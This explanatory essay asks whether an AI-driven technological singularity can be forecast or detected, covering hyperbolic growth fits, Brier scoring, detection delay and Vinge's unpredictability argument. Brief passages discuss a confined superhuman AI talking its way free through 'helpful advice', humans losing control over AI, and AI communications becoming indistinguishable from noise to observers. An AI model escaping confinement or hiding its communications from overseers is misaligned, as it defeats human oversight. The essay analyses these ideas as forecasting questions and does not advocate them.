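# Can a technological singularity from advanced AI be forecast, and how early could it be detected?

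## What a technological singularity is and what forecasting one would mean

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point or period at which AI-driven progress becomes so fast that past trends no longer help predict what comes next. The usual reason for thinking one could occur is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Rapidly accelerating progress from this cause is called an intelligence explosion. Both ideas date from the mid-twentieth century, and writers have since used "singularity" in so many ways that readers learn little from a forecast of one unless the forecaster defines the term.

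The first recorded use of "singularity" in this sense is in an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam wrote only one sentence on the subject and did not suggest a mechanism or a date.

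Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), where he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. In passages transcribed in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

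The step from "better" to "far behind" is the weak part of the argument. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, pointed out that a system could improve itself forever and still stay below a fixed limit. If each generation gains only half as much as the one before, the total never more than doubles. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers three kinds of outcome from the same self-improvement loop: intelligence that explodes, progress that merely runs some multiple faster, and gains that quickly fizzle out.

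### Three meanings of "singularity"

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of the term found in the literature and complained that writers often conflate them. Three of these meanings matter for forecasting.

Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who introduced the term in 1983, meant that people cannot predict what happens once minds greater than human ones exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), called this the original meaning. A more exact name for this limit on prediction is a prediction horizon, the point in the future beyond which a given forecasting method does no better than ignorance. Different methods have different horizons. No meteorologist can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day six months away, but anyone can say that July there will probably be warmer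 than January. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, similarly allowed that some general aspects of society near a singularity might stay predictable, even though that society would become incomprehensible to present-day humans.

The second meaning is closer to the mathematical one, in which a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. Hutter reserves the word for an infinite change in an observable quantity in a finite time. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes a short argument for such a singularity that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and AI systems running on those computers now do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. If this pattern continues,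 the intervals add up to four years, by which time speed has doubled infinitely many times.

An equation whose solution behaves like this has a finite-time blow-up. Sandberg discusses the simplest case,

X′ = gX^φ,

where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ its rate of growth, g a positive constant, and φ a measure of how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and X stays finite at every date. If φ exceeds 1 by any amount, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg found few writers, if any, who think that real progress could do so, and Chalmers grants that the laws of physics probably rule it out. The blow-up date therefore marks a point by which the equation must already have failed. Sandberg still thinks such equations worth having, because they can fit present and near-future growth well and may foreshadow an abrupt change of regime. That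 is fair, but the equation alone cannot reveal how long before the date it stops fitting.

The third meaning is a large, sustained but finite speed-up of progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Economic growth has sped up on that scale before, though over far longer periods. Hutter repeats estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it began, and about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The last change made growth sixty times faster, but growth remained finite throughout. Chalmers also takes the core sense of "singularity" to be an explosion through Good's loop, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

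Current definitions do not always specify how fast the growth must be. The glossary of *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a process in which each round of AI-built AI comes faster than the last, resulting in "exponential growth in AI capabilities". But growth that speeds up with every round is not exponential in the strict sense, which requires a constant doubling time and lets a forecaster extend the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

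### Steady and accelerating growth

Two invented series bring out the difference. Neither is a forecast of AI. Steady growth doubles every 12 months. Accelerating growth also takes 12 months for its first doubling, but each later doubling takes three quarters of the time of the one before: 9 months, then 6.75, then about 5.1. The time it needs for n doublings is

12 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75ⁿ⁻¹) = 48 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ) months.

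| Doublings completed | Total growth | Steady series, month | Accelerating series, month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 24 | 21 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 36 | 27.75 |
| 4 | 16-fold | 48 | 32.8 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 120 | 45.3 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000-fold | 240 | 47.8 |

The first series finishes its second doubling at month 24 and the accelerating series at month 21, a gap that a slightly noisy measure would hide. By month 48, when the first series finishes its fourth doubling, the accelerating series has completed infinitely many. A smooth curve through the accelerating series solves Sandberg's equation with φ at about 1.4.

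Growth is super-exponential if its doubling time keeps shrinking, but it doesn't necessarily reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 12/2, the third 12/3, the fourth 12/4 and so on. The intervals shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. It would still have grown about a billion-fold by month 48, so the absence of a mathematical singularity would make little practical difference to people living through it.

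Walsh cautions that the choice of scale matters, because exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The accelerating series would still bend upwards on that scale, and would still grow without limit as month 48 approached. A test with a maximum score of 100 would flatten both curves near the top, however fast the underlying ability grew.

### Four questions that people run together

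Whether a singularity happens, when it happens, whether it has begun and what follows it are separate questions. Good addressed three of them in one paper, with quite different degrees of confidence. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, but he thought it only "more probable than not" that such a machine would appear within the twentieth century. He asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" about the designs that later machines would produce.

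A person can have a firm view on whether and almost none on when. Chalmers argues that AI far beyond human level will come unless something such as disaster, disinclination or active prevention stops it, and leaves the timing at "within centuries". The same gap opens in pure mathematics. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, built a model in which improvements to AI arrive at random moments. Under some settings an explosion in the model is certain, and its date is still a spread of possible dates. (They stress that their numerical illustrations are not forecasts of AI development.)

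A forecast date can also mislead readers about whether the forecaster expects a singularity at all. Suppose a forecaster gives a singularity a 10% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, a 50% chance of coming by 2035. The probability of a singularity by 2035 is then 5%, but a reader who hears only "my median is 2035" will probably think it is 50%. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* describes the field as divided over both the possibility of an explosion and timelines.

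Detecting that an event has begun is different from forecasting it. Seismologists can detect an earthquake within seconds of its start, even though they couldn't have predicted the day. People disagree about whether a singularity has already begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. But in September, Clark had written with Chan and colleagues that productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably bringing them closer. Clark's two statements are consistent if he used "singularity" in a looser sense in October. They can refer to the same threshold only if the world crossed it in the weeks between.

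Even a correct date for the singularity would leave its consequences largely uncertain. Chan and colleagues consider consequences ranging from medical cures arriving decades early to humanity losing control over AI systems. They also say that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

### Probabilistic forecasts and how to score them

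A probabilistic forecast assigns each possible outcome a probability between 0 and 1. A forecast of an event's date is a curve showing the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year, with some probability left for the possibility that it never happens.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A scoring rule should therefore also reward forecasts that distinguish between them. The Brier score does this. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does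 not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

The rule also gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but announces p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. One can score a whole curve of dates by applying the rule to the statement for each year and averaging the results.

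If Good's "more probable than not" meant 0.6, his forecast scored 0.36 when the century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, while a sceptic's forecast of 0.05 would have scored 0.0025. But this one miss is weak evidence about Good's judgement, since a well-calibrated forecaster who says 60% should miss four times in ten. A first singularity can happen only once, so nobody can build up a record of forecasting one. Forecasters' records have to come from shorter-range questions, and skill on those may not carry over. Von Neumann's record on such questions is hard to judge. Ulam testified that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but that the near-immediate calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely after the war never came. Without a full list of the guesses and their probabilities, no one can tell whether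 he was well calibrated or had a few memorable hits and a miss.

Scoring a forecast also requires an event that people who disagree about AI would agree had occurred. Of the three meanings of "singularity", the infinity will not happen, and a general loss of foresight is hard to verify because it would have to apply even to forecasting methods that nobody has tried. A speed-up can be defined precisely, for example as progress on a named measure at ten times its 2020–2025 average for a full year.

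### The vocabulary of warning

A forecaster can watch for signs of a singularity instead of naming a date. A leading indicator is a measurable quantity, such as spending on chips, that tends to change before the outcome does. A precursor is an event or capability that should come before the outcome and, when observed, makes it more probable. One candidate is an AI system completing a months-long research project without human help.

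A warning based on such signs can come too late or be wrong. Detection delay is the time from the start of a change until the data justify saying it has started. Lead time is the time between the warning and the event. A false alarm is a warning given when the change has not occurred.

In the accelerating series, the doubling time first shortens after month 12. An observer who raises the alarm at the end of the second doubling, in month 21, has a detection delay of 9 months and a lead time of 27 months before the blow-up at month 48. Waiting for a third doubling as confirmation moves the alarm to month 27.75 and cuts the lead time to 20.25 months.

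Waiting those months reduces the risk of a false alarm. Suppose that growth is steady, with a true doubling time of 12 months, and that errors in the measured doubling times are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 months. About one doubling in six will then appear to take 9 months or less, but two in a row will do so only about one time in forty.

Much of the data that an outside observer of AI research would need exists only inside the companies. Chan and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider requiring companies to give governments and outside auditors figures such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce. One stated purpose is to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion.

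## The argument that a singularity hides what comes after it

On one influential view, auditors would have no idea what comes after an intelligence explosion, even if AI companies gave them all the data they asked for and they could detect the explosion on the day it began. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is the classic statement of this view. Vinge expected technology to create minds greater than human ones, most likely through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He called their arrival a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

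### The argument in three steps

Vinge did not set out premises, but his reasoning fits into three steps:

1. A mind that surpasses human minds makes choices that people cannot work out in advance.
2. Once such a mind exists, its choices decide what happens.
3. Therefore no human forecast reaches past its arrival.

He supported the first step mostly by analogy. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. A mind better in kind than a human one, and not merely faster, would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

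Yudkowsky's 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a more exact reason. He sorted singularity thinking into three schools (accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion), each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. The event horizon school's core claim, which he attributed to Vinge, is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is "absolutely unpredictable", because only someone at least as smart as a superhuman mind could know what it would do. As an example, he argued that anyone who always knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did.

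Yudkowsky pointed out that the three strong claims tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to the year 2099 assumes that the curve will still hold after smarter-than-human AI arrives. According to the strong event horizon claim, nobody could know this, and the strong intelligence explosion claim implies that progress will far outpace the curve. A forecaster who accepts the strong event horizon claim can use such curves only up to the singularity.

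"Event horizon" has since gained a second meaning, a point of no return. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces the image to a 1983 essay in which Vinge compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. Klainerman also quotes Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that humanity was on or past the event horizon, and he takes the phrase in this second sense. A black hole's horizon is both a point of no return and a limit on what outsiders can see, but one can exist without the other, as when a driver whose brakes have failed on a straight road can't stop but can still see where the car is going.

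### Predicting a result without predicting the moves

The Deep Blue example is not enough to support the strong claim. *Event Horizon Thesis*, a 2012 entry on the AI Alignment Forum, summarizes the reasoning: if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence, and you are not. This shows only that you cannot *always* predict it. A weak player might guess most of Deep Blue's moves, since many positions have one obvious reply, and still lose because of the few he missed.

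The result of a game can also be easier to predict than the moves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky could not tell the two apart by their moves and would have guessed the same move for either of them in any position, but he could still predict that Kasparov would win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city may be unable to predict a single turn but can be confident of arriving. The article *Vingean uncertainty* makes the general claim that as a program becomes more capable, observers become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome.

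Vinge himself reasoned this way when he argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own houses by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had little doubt that, given years of their own time, they could think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free, even though he didn't know what that advice would be.

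But these predictions depend on knowing what the agent wants. The rules of chess fix Kasparov's aim, and the friend has said where she is driving. No one has that kind of knowledge about a mind that does not exist yet, so *Event Horizon Thesis* replies only that if people can predict a superintelligence's goals, they can predict that it will probably achieve them.

The world also has no short list of legal moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI could surprise people even if it were less competent than they are overall, provided it searched for strategies in places where people search badly. Someone who knew its goal might then correctly predict that it would succeed but miss every side effect. Those side effects can matter to other people, just as the route a car takes to the airport matters to those who live along it, even if the passenger cares only about arriving.

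Hutter argued that in a society of many competing AI systems, competition for resources is likely whatever their builders wanted, because systems that seek more computing resources will spread and the others will die out. He limited this prediction to societies shaped by such competition. A single system, or a tightly governed group of them, could be quite different and more peaceful. To use his prediction, a forecaster would first have to predict how many independent systems there will be.

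Physical laws would limit any mind, however intelligent. Hutter points out that a fixed amount of matter can only be made into so powerful a computer, and that expansion into space cannot happen faster than light. But he also thinks today's computers are so far below these limits that there is room for almost any change people might care about.

### Factories, laws and energy

The second step leaves out everything else that shapes events. Hutter notes that the hardware has to be manufactured, and he expects robots in factories to do it. Klainerman, who doubts that self-sustaining AI progress is near, observes that even an AI that improved itself without human help would need computing resources, power and data. So a forecaster could say quite a lot about the first weeks after a superhuman mind arrived, because the world would have roughly as many power stations and chip factories as it had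 the month before, and nearly all the same laws.

Vinge's defenders can reply that these constraints would weaken. Hutter expects people to play a smaller and smaller part in building hardware, until they only watch a transformation of matter they cannot understand. Vinge thought laws would achieve little, because the advantages of automation are so large that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

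Both replies are reasonable, but they make the second step depend on how fast the change happens. Vinge thought the world could be in a "Post-Human era" within a month or two of the event, or even a day or two. If new factories and power stations still take years to build, people's ability to predict the future would decline over years rather than disappear on a particular day.

Fast progress would reduce how far ahead people could forecast, even if no mind were beyond human understanding. Suppose that, in the hypothetical accelerating series from the previous section, a forecaster's methods always work for only the next two doublings. At the start, she can forecast 21 months ahead. After four doublings she can forecast about 6.6 months ahead, and after ten, about five weeks.

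### Wide probabilities are still forecasts

Even if the first two steps were right, the conclusion would not follow. Someone on a mailing list told Hanson that, if a singularity came before 2098, the only things one could safely rule out about that year were violations of physical law. Hanson replied in *Re: The Singularity* (1998) that a forecaster can be more accurate without ruling anything out, by putting better probabilities on the possibilities.

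For example, forecasters could be asked whether the world will use more electricity five years after the first superhuman mind arrives than it did on the day of arrival, and graded by Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows nothing says 50% and scores 0.25. If the evidence justifies 70%, a forecaster who says 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. That is only slightly better, but it is enough to put the question inside the method's prediction horizon.

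A defender of Vinge's view could object that if all current models must be discarded, so must the one that produced the 70% figure, and that nobody has a track record of forecasting worlds with superhuman minds. This is a good reason to move most such probabilities closer to 50%, but Vinge's conclusion requires showing that nothing people know today justifies moving any of them away from 50%.

Vinge's own claim was weaker than literal unknowability. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) argued only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson had by then written that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Finney (1998), another participant, granted that people might be like ants beside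 such minds, but noted that ants successfully predict some of what humans do. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) presented the singularity as one scenario among several and described it as "a little extreme".

The weaker claim is much easier to believe, and it leaves people with a reason to prepare. If they could foresee nothing, they would have no reason to think that any precaution would help more than it harmed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists problems to work on in advance, including a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, new kinds of weapon and the rights of digital beings. These forecasts cover the kinds of trouble to expect, and they could be useful even if every detail turned out differently.

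### What outsiders would see

Hutter asked what people would notice during an explosion they took no part in. He imagined a society of software minds running on a fixed amount of matter that turned into ever better computers. Human observers could follow events at first, but as the society sped up, they would have to record it and replay it slowly, and they would fall further behind. If the software minds lived a thousand times faster than people, one day in their society would take 1,000 days to watch at a human pace. Eventually the recording equipment would fail to keep up too.

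The observers could then measure only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties, and Hutter doubted that they would still connect these properties with intelligence. His second reason came from information theory. An efficient society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise to anyone who cannot decode it.

He allowed one exception. If intelligence has an upper limit and humans are fairly close to it, the software minds would differ from people mainly in speed and in how much information they had, and a slow replay would make sense. He thought humans were unlikely to be that close.

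Hutter's claim is about the later stages of an explosion, so it is not evidence that the beginning would be hard to see. It also depends on the society keeping to itself. If the society expanded outwards, people would soon be competing with it for resources, and they would certainly notice that, even if they didn't understand the reasons. But they might no longer be able to tell that *intelligence* was speeding up. Late in the process, energy use or the number of computers would be a more useful measure than tests of how clever the systems seem.

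### How the horizon of a chaotic system differs

Weather and pinball also have prediction horizons, but theirs arise because small differences grow. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* describes two balls that approach the same round pin on almost the same line. Because the pin is curved, the balls strike it at slightly different angles. The rebound doubles the difference in angle, and the balls move further apart on the way to the next pin.

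If small errors grow exponentially, the horizon is easy to calculate. Let d₀ be the error in the first measurement, D the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, and τ the error-growth time, in which an error grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). After time t the error is d₀ × exp(t/τ), and it reaches D at

T = τ × ln(D/d₀).

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides the initial error d₀ by 1,000. Since ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, this adds only about seven error-growth times to the forecast. A millionfold improvement adds about fourteen. If each bounce in a pinball machine made the error ten times larger, aiming a thousand times more precisely would let the player predict three more bounces.

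The forecasting horizon for a chaotic system stays the same distance ahead, so a forecaster who waits a day can see a day further. Vinge's horizon is fixed to an event, the singularity, and people get closer to it every year. He wrote that science-fiction writers could once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now found their best extrapolations reached the unknowable "soon".

Better measurements would not push Vinge's horizon back at all, because forecasters lack the ability to work out what a smarter mind would choose. More capable forecasters might push it back. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that someone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves *without machine aid*, and people living after a singularity might have plenty of that aid.

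Chaos also amplifies small disturbances, whereas an agent with a goal corrects for them. The friend who finds a road closed takes another road to the airport. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* noted that even a thermostat does this. He could predict a room's temperature indefinitely but not when the heating would come on, since that depended on the weather and how many people were in the room. So a superhuman mind's actions could be far harder to predict than a pinball's path, even if some of their results could be predicted much more easily.

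### The date is a separate question

The three steps don't rule out forecasting *when* the event will come, and Vinge did so in the same essay. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a range that has four years left. He named years because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely.

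He based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. This is consistent with his claim that models fail after the singularity, because he extended the trend only through the years when people would still be doing the research.

Even so, the range was not very secure. At an August 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, participants disagreed about how far computers were from the raw power of a human brain. Some thought the largest machines were within a factor of 1,000 of it, while others suspected a gap of up to ten billion. At one doubling every 18 months, the pace Hutter gives for Moore's law, closing the smaller gap would take about 15 years, until 2007, and closing the larger one about 50, until 2042. Neither date includes any extra time needed to write the software. Vinge added that if the larger gap was right, hardware progress might level off before closing it, and the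 singularity might never come.

He was even less sure of the exact moment. He thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it.

### Knowing that a technology is coming without knowing when

Some people claim to know that superhuman AI is coming but decline to give even a range of dates. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this position in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish easy calls from hard calls, and they count the date of dangerous AI as a hard one. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 he wrote a letter to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years.

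The example shows that a person can know a weapon is possible without knowing when it will be built. Whether it is possible depends on physics, while the date also depends on money, mistakes and politics, including how the American government would respond to Szilard's letter. But the example cannot show that superhuman AI is easy to predict. People remember Szilard because the bomb worked, and a fair test of this kind of confidence would also count the people who were just as sure about technologies that never arrived.

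Klainerman disputes this part. He grants that some AI systems already improve some of their own components, such as the algorithms used to train them. He compares this with seventy years of attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals, in which researchers have produced many of the components but have not got them to sustain one another. If self-improving AI is similar, progress on the parts is little evidence of whether the whole will ever run by itself. If the parts only need to get better, Szilard is the closer comparison. Arguments about dates will not settle this disagreement, because it is about mechanisms.

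Yudkowsky and Soares argue more convincingly that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far away. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the world may get no clear warning of superhuman AI, and that experts have often changed their published forecasts for advanced AI by years at a time.

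Someone who doesn't know when a technology will arrive is still committed to some probabilities. If they are 90% sure that it will arrive within a century, and have no reason to favour any year over another, they should give each year a 0.9% chance and the next ten years a combined 9% chance. A more precise forecast requires evidence that some years are more likely than others.

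## Singularity dates drawn from long-run growth curves

Several researchers have tried to date the singularity by fitting an accelerating curve to past population and economic growth, then finding the year when the curve reaches infinity. The best-known date found this way is Friday, 13 November 2026.

### World population and the year 2026

The date is the work of three members of an electrical engineering department. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with a power of population size, and the best fit was

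N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is world population and t is the calendar year. This is a solution of Sandberg's blow-up equation, X′ = gX^φ, with φ at about 2. The estimates typically differ from the curve by only 7%.

The 0.87 in the estimated date corresponds to mid-November, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the choice of a Friday the 13th was a joke. Von Foerster and colleagues were more serious in claiming that the date was approximately right. They wrote that Charlemagne, with the equation and the population evidence of his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They measured these errors against the date from their own fit, because the predicted event had not yet happened, so the shrinking errors show only that the data kept following one curve until 1958.

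A model by the economist Michael Kremer, described in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), gives a plausible reason why φ should be about 2. In the model, more people have more ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. If output per person stays at subsistence level, better technology only means that the same land feeds more people. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, so the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of the population.

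### When the fit broke

The formula gives a population of 2.8 billion for 1960 (the real figure was about 3 billion), 6.9 billion for 2000 (just over 6 billion) and 27 billion for 2020 (just under 8 billion). It predicts an infinite population in November 2026, and Li and colleagues noted in October 2026 that the population was still finite.

The gap appeared first in the growth rates. The table compares actual growth between round-number populations with growth under the formula. The last column gives the blow-up date implied by the two populations in each row alone, assuming a simple hyperbola (an exponent of 1 instead of 0.99). On such a curve, 1/N, where N is the population in billions, falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the blow-up date. Between 1927 and 1960, for example, 1/N fell from 1/2 to 1/3, a drop of 1/6 in 33 years. At that rate, the remaining 1/3 would take another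 66 years, until 2026.

| Years | World population, billions | Actual growth per year | Growth per year on the formula | Implied blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927–1960 | 2 to 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2026 |
| 1960–1974 | 3 to 4 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2016 |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2039 |
| 1987–1999 | 5 to 6 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2059 |
| 1999–2011 | 6 to 7 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 2083 |
| 2011–2022 | 7 to 8 | 1.2% | 11.2% | 2099 |

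If growth had followed the hyperbola, every row would give the same date. Instead, an observer in 1974 would have expected the singularity in 42 years, and an observer in 2022 would have expected it in 77.

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The formula had growth passing 2.1% in about 1980 and continuing to rise, so anyone who compared growth rates could have seen the failure by then. The failure took longer to show in population size, because growth had run ahead of the formula in the 1960s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that in 1994, about halfway to the date, the population was still ahead of the formula. By 1999 it was about 10% behind. Even the growth rates took time to interpret, since a peak might be temporary. Three decades after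 the 1968 peak, Johansen and Sornette still called it an all-time peak with "preliminary?" in brackets.

The forecast failed because of a change in the last step of Kremer's loop, from better technology to more people, and not because of a food shortage. Von Foerster and colleagues had expected technology to keep feeding everyone, and joked that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "will be squeezed to death". Instead, as Roodman notes, women in most of the world have been having fewer children while living standards have risen. The shape of the curve up to 1958 could not have revealed this change in advance, because the old relationship had held through nearly all the data.

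### Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052

Johansen and Sornette extended the method to the economy. They used United Nations population figures for the years 0 to 1998, an estimate of world output over the same period, and stock-market indices, including a Dow Jones series reconstructed back to 1790. All had grown faster than exponentially over the long run.

A plain power law fitted to population put the blow-up in 2078. Similar fits to two American share indices, the Dow Jones and the S&P, gave 2068 and 2067. Johansen and Sornette then fitted the population data with a curve whose oscillations speed up as the blow-up approaches. This curve had about a quarter of the error and moved the date to 2056, although a second solution of the same equation gave 2079. When they refitted it with points added or removed at either end, seven of eight versions gave dates within 2052 ± 10, and the exception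 used data only up to 1970.

The ten-year margin therefore accounts for the choice of data points but not the choice of curve, and adding the oscillations by itself moved the date by 22 years. The agreement with the stock market is also weaker than it looks. A more elaborate oscillating fit to the Dow Jones gave 2053, but Johansen and Sornette accepted only fits whose parameters fell within ranges they had chosen, based partly on earlier studies of market crashes. This requirement ruled out most of the candidate fits.

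That fit projected that the Dow Jones would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though Johansen and Sornette advised taking the extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt". The index ended 2020 at about 30,600.

They knew that population growth was already slowing, but did not think this counted against their forecast. They argued that friction and finite size round off every singularity in nature, so the slowdown was a sign that the transition to a new regime had begun. They put the peak in growth at 1970, about 80 years before the predicted date of 2052, a gap of only 4% of a 2,000-year record. But 80 years is a long time for anyone trying to predict when the change will come, and it was longer than the 51 years that remained when they made the forecast. The argument also makes the date very hard to refute, because both faster and slower growth would fit it.

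### Roodman's random model of world output

Roodman, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted his model to economic output instead of population because he thought output was a better sign of a society's capacity to innovate. His series, in which the early figures are educated guesses, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

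His equation lets growth speed up as the economy gets larger, and adds random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death. He simulated thousands of alternative histories. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the median explosion came in 1527. One simulated economy exploded by 3000 BCE, and others had still not exploded by 5000 CE. Starting from the actual output of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

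The model also implied a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output, starting from 2019, would never blow up. Nobody should be that confident about the world economy. The figure is so extreme because, as Roodman notes, his ranges cover random events and errors in fitting the equation, but not the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

He tested the model at earlier dates by fitting it only to the data before each one, simulating the path to the next data point, and checking where actual output fell among the simulations. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the simulated range. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of simulations, and all four points since 1990 were low. The Industrial Revolution was more abrupt, and recent growth has been slower and steadier, than earlier history implied.

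Output has recently grown more slowly than it would on a smooth curve that becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman puts output on that curve at $500 trillion ten years before it becomes infinite and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, so its growth rate is roughly 1.8 divided by the number of years left. That is more than 6% a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year.

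Other studies found that the acceleration had stopped. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) took the reciprocal of world output, which follows a straight line when growth is hyperbolic, and found that the line later bent onto a slower path. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), with data up to 2014, found that the growth rate was settling at about 2.5% a year, which is exponential growth.

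*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) again gives a median date of 2047. Roodman grants that a reasonable forecaster who considers details such as slowing population growth would expect economic growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less. But he argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. If output funds research as well as factories and workers, then doubling all three, along with technology, quadruples output, and the next round of investment is correspondingly larger. Standard models avoid an explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the world becomes.

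This is a good argument against treating steady growth as a law of nature. It is much weaker support for the 2047 date, which depends on the old relationship between size and growth returning soon. The data since 1990 show no sign of that.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what recent data should look like if a singularity were approaching, rather than extending a curve. He argued that the answer depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, the fast-improving part of the economy comes to dominate and growth speeds up. Otherwise, the slow parts limit overall growth, just as a restaurant with an instant oven still has to wait for its deliveries.

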